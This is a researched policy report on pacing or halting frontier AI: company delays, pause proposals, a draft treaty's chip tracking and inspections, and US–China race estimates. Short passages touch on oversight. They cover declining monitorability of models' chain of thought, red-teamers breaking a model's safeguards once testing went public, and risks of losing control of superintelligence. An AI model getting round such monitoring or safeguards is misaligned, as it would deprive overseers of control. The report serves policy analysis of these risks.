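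Any text has some unavoidable uncertainty, and nobody knows how much. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger leaps in ability. Thresholds would then have to be closer together, at the stage when measurement errors mattered most.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Developers now rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, which Pachocki expects to become less dependable. He suggests that developers should not pass the first limit until they have something like a successor to this method. But *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that he does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The statement of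 30 November also includes no number, enforcer or penalty. It calls for shared standards but does not give government a particular role. For now, it is a proposal for what companies might agree on, and is much further from a draft law than Amodei's.

### What companies have done without a law

Companies have already slowed some of their work voluntarily. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". That month it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

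Anthropic's latest delay postpones the start of training for a new model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*). The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others are following, including some of the company's senior technical leaders.

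Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, they delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right, since six weeks is a long time to give a competitor but most of Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

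Employees had asked for a way to slow down before their employers proposed one. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A copy of the signatures posted online on 28 July lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that the number soon reached 1,224 and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The letter is good evidence that the concern is widespread among people who build these systems, but weaker evidence for any particular policy, since people who want very different limits on the pace of development can all agree that it should be possible to slow down.

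Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. As thezvi notes, Anthropic states in the prospectus for its share sale that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

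Competition explains much of this. If a company slows down alone, its rivals may overtake it. Pachocki wrote in September that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. OpenAI complains that it must now make important safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. A law that bound every American frontier company would keep any of them from falling behind domestic rivals by slowing down alone, but Chinese competitors could still overtake them.

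### Motives, access and power

Many people suspect that Anthropic is presenting commercial decisions as restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and will not see the new one. Anthropic's October prospectus had listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and the company released new models ten days before its shares began trading. On the day of Amodei's essay the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

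A more suspicious version of the charge is that Anthropic missed its own schedule and now wants the law to make competitors wait. But a mandatory waiting period would bind Anthropic too, and would most set back whichever company had the best model for research. The company's actions in Congress will be better evidence than its essays. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his framework as possible one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI likes the essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, because the only federal bill it has promoted was the weak draft that leaked in October. He proposes that someone write the law Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

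Embedded evaluators could answer some of these doubts, if they can see enough. thezvi calls the companies' promise to admit them excellent, but says the companies have not given the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. For its report on Anthropic in November, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the increase to AI's own contribution to the research. Outsiders could hardly have learned this any other way, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. A law could let evaluators pass confidential evidence to a regulator even when the company will not let them publish it.

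Other critics fear the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but officials would still have discretion. An official could punish a company by declaring its model's safeguards inadequate, and under this proposal that power would extend to training and internal research. Letting companies appeal to a court and making officials publish their reasons would help. Lifland expects disputed judgements and "many huge problems", but still prefers a government veto to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

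For many safety researchers, the proposed limits are simply too loose. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit organisation, says that nothing in the essay would prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically. METR's figures give his objection some force. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, even the full one-third cut from a 90-day wait would leave it

2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33

times as fast as it was a year earlier. Amodei's reply is that the agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and that the capability thresholds could stop a model altogether. This makes the proposal potentially much stricter than its opening numbers, but it depends on an agency that is willing to use those powers against the country's most valuable AI companies.

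Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, not the one or two that Amodei hopes to gain. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

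## Halting development: pauses, moratoria and a ban on superintelligence

Some people think that even a slower advance in AI would be too dangerous, and want development to stop. They use "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" loosely, so it helps to ask what would have to stop, who would have to comply and what would end the halt.

A pause ends on a set date, a conditional moratorium ends when stated conditions are met, and a prohibition lasts until lawmakers repeal it. The difference matters most when people can't agree on what to do next, because a pause then expires, while a conditional moratorium or a prohibition stays in force.

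### What campaigners have asked for

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

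Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group PauseAI. It wants an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

| Call | What stops | Whom it binds | What ends it |
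|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI developers, voluntarily at first | A date at least six months away |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general systems | All countries, through a treaty | Knowing how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |

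Despite their different names, the pause sought by PauseAI and the 2025 "prohibition" are both conditional moratoria, since both would let development resume. Two bills from September 2026, one from Sanders and Casar in the United States and one from the British MP Alex Sobel, would write a ban on superintelligence into national law. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which seldom passes without the government's support. Neither law could bind developers in China.

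No major developer announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing. Companies invested heavily in larger training runs, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The letter probably did make governments treat AI as a more urgent problem.

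Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Bill Gates did not think asking one group to pause would solve anything. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and others objected that it focused on science fiction while existing systems were doing harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted an indefinite halt. The letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute suggested using training computation as a measure, but OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so its rivals would have had to guess the limit.

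### A draft treaty

Researchers at MIRI have produced the most detailed design for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide coalition. People could keep using existing AI models, but nobody could train much more capable ones.

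The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, the ban therefore depends on the limits on computation, chips and research.

Training with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would be illegal. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone can already download many models trained above the upper limit, so a separate rule would forbid training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine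 and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the upper limit low to leave a safety margin for better training methods. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Much of the margin may already be gone. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as they assume, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would match one of about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025.

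### Finding the chips

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 reaches the upper limit after

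10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

or about two years. Larger clusters would get there much sooner, so authorities would look for them first.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Authorities register it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
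| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of up to 1,000 chips, this schedule allows about as much time as they would need to exceed the limit. It doesn't quite match the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above the 16-chip threshold.

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find clusters of 10,000 chips from their buildings and power supply. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, so finding such small clusters would depend on sales records, police work and informers. Smuggling makes the sales records unreliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China.

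A developer could also split a training run among several hidden sites. Ten sites with 16 chips each would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days if they could work together efficiently. The draft counts linked sites as a single cluster and bans research on this kind of training, but inspectors would still have to find the sites.

New chips should be easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Taiwan's status is a diplomatic problem for any treaty with China, but Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the United States that could serve as a model.

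Inspectors would check what the chips at declared sites were doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could run models for customers but not do large training runs. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If the inspectors still could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

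### Limits on research

To keep better methods from undermining its limits on computation, the draft also forbids research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the halt last. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone brought as much progress as roughly two ordinary years.

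Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work, so governments might be able to monitor the most important people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small group using ordinary computers might find an entirely different route to powerful AI.

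In the United States, the ban on publishing would almost certainly face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. A 1979 case, in which the government tried to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb, might have led to a decision, but the government dropped it.

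### Inspections and violations

The United States and China would form the treaty's Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. The council could admit other members later, but its amendments would also bind countries that had no vote on them.

The need for consensus weakens challenge inspections, one of the main safeguards. A country that suspected a secret project could request one, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. Both powers would still have inspectors at declared sites, as well as their own intelligence agencies, but the draft would be stronger with the convention's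 rule.

Countries would normally respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions first. As a last resort, a country could sabotage another's AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether or not the target had signed the treaty. Signatories would promise in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The paper cites the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear power might well ignore the promise after its data centres were bombed, so the threat is much more credible against small countries than between the two countries that matter most.

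Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also accept that it would mean forgoing useful technology, giving up America's lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. Their most important admission now may be that if models could largely automate AI research, authorities would have to control the models' use as well as their training, which would require more invasive monitoring. They thought a treaty could concentrate on training because running the models of August 2025 would not obviously do much to advance that research.

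METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this condition is closer to being met than in 2025. A treaty that let companies keep their data centres and best existing models would therefore need stricter rules on internal use than the draft contains.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include PauseAI's founder, would rely more on the hardware itself for their "pause button". Besides tracking chips and checking buyers' identities, they would limit how many chips manufacturers produce and build computation limits into the chips. They compare this to income tax, which employers withhold before workers can spend the money and officials audit afterwards. Because their plan acts only on computing hardware and doesn't ban research, it is less intrusive but more vulnerable to improved training methods.

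### How a halt would end

Most proposals explain how to begin a halt in far more detail than how to end one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, and found that none defines a point of success at which the agreement would end. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early. This gap is more of a problem for a halt on AI, whose supporters mostly want advanced AI eventually, than for a ban on biological weapons, which nobody hopes to lift.

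The parties would need to agree on why they had stopped, because a government worried about rogue AI would want different evidence before resuming development than one worried about unemployment or a rival's weapons. Companies would also try to satisfy any condition on paper, while opponents of AI might try to prevent anyone from satisfying it.

Finke uses his own judgement to grade the possible conditions on how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily countries could verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

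| What would end or relax the halt | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom for governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

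The conditions for ending a halt that are easiest to verify are not the most informative. Everyone can tell when a date has passed, but that is no evidence of safety. A few years without incidents would be mildly reassuring about existing models but would prove little about stronger ones. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident deliberately.

Most supporters of a halt care about progress in safety, but it is hard to devise a test for it. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The model would still have met a treaty requirement to withstand 3,000 hours of such testing.

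Someone also has to decide when the conditions hold. The 2025 statement on superintelligence doesn't specify who would judge whether there is scientific consensus or public support. A council of experts could decide, but governments might weigh the risks differently and would be reluctant to give up control. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, and would leave the decision to the United States and China.

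Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. In the meantime, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree by the end, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. Presumably it would also end if they failed to agree on an extension, so a government eager to resume would only have to reject every proposal. Under the MIRI draft, the halt instead continues until both the United States and China agree to lift it, so either could prolong it indefinitely.

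A frustrated government could still withdraw. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A country leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Finke would require only four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members could react if an outsider began to catch up. But this would leave the other members little time to respond if the departing country already had data centres.

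Raising the limit gradually, as Finke also envisages, would probably be safer than removing it all at once. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP by tripling the limit each time would take five steps. Researchers could study the models at each level, and governments could stop raising the limit if the researchers found something alarming. If the limit disappeared on a known date, companies would prepare for that date and then race.

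### Whether stopping is easier than regulating

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger argues that a halt is an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level than the alternatives. His claim is narrower than the title suggests, because he regards a halt as one form of regulation and leaves aside the politics of getting governments to adopt it.

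If the United States and China let AI development continue under safety rules, they would have to agree on which uses of computing power to allow and which tests a model must pass. Each would prefer tests that suited its own models, and developers could train models to pass them. Krueger thinks each such judgement is a point at which an agreement could fail. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being settled, independently of the others, the chance of settling all n of them is

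0.95^n

or 86 per cent for three judgements and 36 per cent for twenty.

Krueger also thinks a halt would give other countries more time to respond to cheating. A country with chips and trained models could renounce a safety agreement and become a threat within months or even days. He would therefore dismantle the industry that makes AI chips, so that a violator would need years to rebuild it.

A clear limit on an activity requires fewer judgements than a set of safety conditions, but the MIRI draft, which is meant to be a halt, still requires many. Officials would have to decide what counts as an AI chip, which techniques belong on the approved list, which research is too general and when a military strike is proportionate. Krueger avoids many of these questions by banning much more, which would also mean giving up much more. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating AI chips but decided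 that the extra safety was not clearly worth the loss of existing AI services.

A ban also increases the temptation to cheat. Suppose that secretly building a forbidden model is worth G if nobody notices and costs L if someone does, while obeying the rules is worth R. Cheating pays when the chance of detection is below

(G − R) ÷ (G + L)

Suppose a developer gains 100 by cheating undetected and loses 50 if caught. Under a licensing system that lets honest developers earn 40, inspectors need to catch at least 40 per cent of cheats to make cheating no more profitable than complying. Under a ban, honest developers earn nothing from the forbidden work, so inspectors need to catch at least 67 per cent. They might manage it, since any large training run would be a violation and they would not have to assess its safety. A ban is therefore easier to enforce only if it improves detection by more than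 enough to offset the stronger incentive to cheat.

Past treaties suggest that inspections matter more than the simplicity of the rule. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a complete ban with no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. The START treaty of 1991 let the United States and the Soviet Union keep thousands of nuclear warheads under complicated limits, but inspectors carried out hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and the United States and Russia met the limits.

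Krueger's decision to set politics aside also favours his conclusion. A government that would cheat on safety rules to get ahead of its rivals has the same reason not to sign a ban. He can fairly reply that assuming governments adopt a policy doesn't require assuming that everyone will obey it. But if a ban is much less likely to be adopted, that could outweigh the advantage of easier enforcement. One reader of Krueger's essay replies that mandatory safety standards could pass sooner and would keep development with visible companies, whereas a pause would leave it to rogue or secret projects.

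Krueger is probably right about agreements between rival powers on the most dangerous systems, because neither side can trust the other's safety tests. His argument is weaker within one country, where a single authority can choose the tests and change them. It is also an argument against safety rules only if those rules have to make the risk acceptable by themselves.

### Building a halt in stages

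David Manheim, who studies policy on catastrophic risks, agrees with much of Krueger's argument but thinks it creates an unnecessary conflict between approaches he sees as complementary. Countries can deal with fraud, discrimination and liability through their own laws, where a treaty would add little, but no country can end an international race by regulating only its own companies. In his view, researchers develop ways to measure AI systems, regulators make companies use them, and treaties give rival countries a reason to hold back together. An agency that has learned to audit companies at home will also be better at checking compliance with a treaty.

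Krueger has since revised his essay to say that he does not oppose other forms of regulation. He thinks a halt would help countries regulate as they wish, because they would worry less about losing their competitive position.

In 2023 Manheim argued that nobody could monitor an immediate temporary pause, let alone enforce it, and that a company or country that stopped alone would mostly help the least responsible developers. He wanted governments to first register large AI models, enforce existing laws against misuse and clarify who had the power to ban a model. He also wanted every country to pass a law banning systems larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed them. No country passed such a law, which would have given negotiators a deadline because all larger systems would have become illegal without that body.

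Scher and colleagues outline a similar path, though they present it as one possibility and not a recommendation. The United States and China would start by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later, they would exchange confidential information about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking each other's chips before the full treaty took effect.

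The early steps would be useful even if a halt never followed, and arms control has often developed this way. But the process can take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START on and off for nine years. If AI training became three times as efficient every year, a treaty that took nine years to negotiate would have to control training runs almost 20,000 times smaller than those that worried the negotiators at the start.

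## Whether a slowdown or halt would hold

A slowdown or halt could fail even after governments agreed to it. Rivals might use the time to catch up, or the progress that companies put off might arrive all at once when the limit ended. If the limit held, it might give its enforcers too much power or delay medicines that would have saved many lives.

### The race as a game

Americans who oppose slowing down often argue that China would carry on regardless. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". Anthropic hopes that democracies will have a commanding lead by 2028, and wants tighter chip controls and action against the copying of American models to secure it. Both measures would also help Anthropic against its competitors.

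The race resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each make the better choice for themselves end up worse off than if both had held back. Suppose America and China each decide whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Whatever China does, America gets more by racing, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2, although they could have had 3.

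Suppose that racing might also cause a disaster that hurts both countries equally. The chance is 10 per cent if one races and 15 per cent if both do. The table shows each country's result after subtracting the expected loss, with America's first in each pair.

| | No shared danger | Disaster costs each country 20 | Disaster costs each country 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
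| America slows, China races | 0, 4 | −2, 2 | −5, −1 |
| America races, China slows | 4, 0 | 2, −2 | −1, −5 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | −1, −1 | −5.5, −5.5 |

When a disaster would cost 20, each country does best by copying the other. Both would slow down if they trusted each other to do so, which makes verification very valuable. At 50, slowing down is better even if the other country races. If L is the cost of the disaster, it pays to match a slowdown when

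0.10 × L > 1, or L > 10

and to slow down alone when

(0.15 − 0.10) × L > 2, or L > 40

The numbers are invented, but they show how two people who agree about China can disagree about racing because one fears the technology more. *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that people who expect advanced AI to be very hard to control see a race as "competing to be the one with the privilege of killing everyone".

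But a government may also regard defeat as a disaster. If losing the race to a rival is worth −10 instead of 0, a country should slow down alone only when L is above 240. Finke suggests that countries accepted nuclear inspections because they greatly feared nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Finke assumes that governments ready to negotiate a limit on AI would feel a comparable fear, but President Trump, at least, has not shown it.

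### What an American slowdown would do to Chinese AI

The game assumes that a country that slows down alone will lose. In December 2026 ChinaTalk examined whether that is true of the United States. It started from Epoch AI's estimate that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk would add about two months to that gap, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer.

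On computing power alone, the lead should be larger. The top American companies have about 16 times as much as their Chinese competitors, which the think tank IFP estimates should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese companies recover about half of this through distillation, which the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) defined for the US Senate as prompting one model to produce training data for another. The remaining lead is

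13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months

which is close to what Epoch measured.

Distillation is much cheaper than the reinforcement learning whose results it copies. A small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

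ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" for the way trailing AI developers benefit from the leaders' work, much as a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Followers can also buy older training data at a discount, steal secrets or learn that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

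ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. One restricts what American companies can use, for example by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. IFP's figures imply that each doubling of computing power adds about 3.25 months to the American lead, since a 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If American companies gave up half of their computing power, their expected lead would fall from 13 months to 9.75. Their actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25 if distillation still closed 6.5 months of the gap, or to about 4.9 if it still closed half the gap. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such restrictions would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. A permanent cap would be riskier, because every further doubling of Chinese computing power would shorten the expected lead by about another 3.25 months.

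Another kind of slowdown makes companies hold new models longer before release. A six-month hold would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects America's true lead to survive and perhaps grow. But a hold does not slow research inside American companies, so it does little about the dangers that arise there.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without necessarily needing an agreement with China. Acting alone is even easier to defend for light rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that publishing a safety policy and testing for dangerous abilities are relatively cheap, so they could hardly decide a race. If America alone halted development, however, Chinese developers would catch up after roughly seven to 14 months on these figures, and sooner if they stole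 the models they were trying to match.

### What could overturn the estimate

ChinaTalk acknowledges that the 6.5-month figure for distillation is based on little evidence. If Chinese companies owe more of their progress to their own research than the figure implies, they would slow down less when American companies did.

American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic reports that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the defences last, China will fall further behind even without an American slowdown, but it will also lose less if American companies hold back releases. The defences may not last, because companies can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software still sees the code and most of the actions it took. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million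 came from a campaign aimed at this kind of programming, which is also the skill most useful for automating AI research.

China's access to computing power could change too. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing power by remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. If new American controls removed both, the lead would grow by about 2.8 months, assuming each doubling of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power adds 3.25 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months. But China's largest technology companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and middlemen may be able to lease computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Chinese chips are also improving. According to Epoch AI's *Why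 China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the best Western chips were about ten times as powerful as China's best in 2018, but later they were only about three times as powerful.

As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a seven-month American lead usually means that American models were as good seven months ago as Chinese models are now. China could need longer than that to catch up. If Chinese developers could advance only half as fast without American models to copy, they would need 14 months.

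The most serious uncertainty is whether AI will keep improving with computing power as it has in the past. If American law restricted the use of AI to build better AI while a Chinese company did so freely, the company might make up a seven-month lag much faster than these figures suggest. Waiting periods on self-improvement are meant for this situation, so this is where governments would most need evidence from earlier years, but that evidence may also be least reliable here.

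Even good estimates might not settle the argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Many of the reasons for thinking China is about to overtake the United States are also weak. China generates about twice as much electricity, for example, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. And of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

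China may also have its own reasons to hold back. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* expects a Chinese company to match Anthropic's Mythos model soon, and considers whether Beijing would then license such models, lock them down or let companies release them. The Chinese government already reviews chatbots for political content, so it is unlikely to ignore a model that can break into its own networks.

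### Progress stored up during a pause

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Most proposals at the time would have stopped the training of larger models but left the chip industry alone. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every 2.5 years, then after t years it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/2.5)

or 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. Once the pause ended, developers could use all of this at once. Belrose thought sudden jumps were where almost all the risk of losing control of AI came from, because people would have little time to find and correct mistakes at each level.

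A pause would also leave safety researchers with no newer models to study. Belrose noted that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they mostly worked on theory, little of which proved useful for the models that followed.

The size of the jump depends on how much a pause would discourage investment. If training methods and chips kept improving at the yearly rates used earlier (threefold and 1.3-fold), a company could do about 15 times as much training for the same money after a two-year pause. If companies built fewer chip factories and did less research because they could not sell the results, the yearly improvements might fall to 1.5-fold and 1.1-fold, and the jump would be about 2.7-fold.

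The largest training runs have recently grown about 15-fold a year, counting better methods. At that rate they would grow 225-fold in two years without a pause, so a 15-fold jump after a pause would still leave AI less advanced than if nobody had paused. But Belrose worries that a company could make that jump, about a year's normal progress, in a single training run. Thomas Larsen, then at the Center for AI Policy, agreed that a short pause would mostly postpone training runs while companies stockpiled chips. He favoured building the capacity for a long pause that would end only when strong safety measures were in place.

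Governments could raise the limit threefold at a time, which would spread a 15-fold jump over three steps. Belrose doubted that they would follow such a careful schedule, because ending a pause would be a political fight. The doubt is fair, but it applies less to a law that sets the steps in advance and lets an agency halt the increases between steps.

Belrose's point about safety research is weaker now than in 2023, because a pause today would leave researchers with much more capable models to study. But pausing late, when research is most useful, leaves less room for error if someone has misjudged where the danger begins.

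### The power to enforce a halt

A pause that also covers chips and research lets less progress build up for use when it ends, but it needs stronger enforcement. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have governments track chips, monitor researchers, ban some publications and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Belrose opposes even an effective global pause, arguing that the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

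The argument is stronger for a halt than for most laws. People can usually escape a bad government's rules by moving abroad, but a halt has to apply everywhere to work. As training methods improve, it also has to cover smaller and smaller computers, so surveillance grows the longer the halt lasts. And if the enforcers secretly continued to develop AI, they would have a technology that nobody else was allowed to have.

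The International Atomic Energy Agency has agreements to monitor nuclear material in more than 180 countries without having become a world government. It has no army and depends on its members to act on its findings. The draft AI treaty also requires the United States and China to agree on major decisions, so neither could use the treaty's powers alone, though together they could still impose their will on everyone else. Unrestricted development could concentrate power too, since the first company or government to control superintelligence might be able to dominate the rest.

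Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides. They therefore want any new policy to avoid creating an apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. A waiting period for a handful of American companies meets this condition more easily than a worldwide halt, because it requires inspectors in only a few offices and no surveillance of ordinary computer owners. A halt would be less dangerous if it expired unless countries renewed it, and if one body did the monitoring and another decided on the punishments.

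### What a delay would cost

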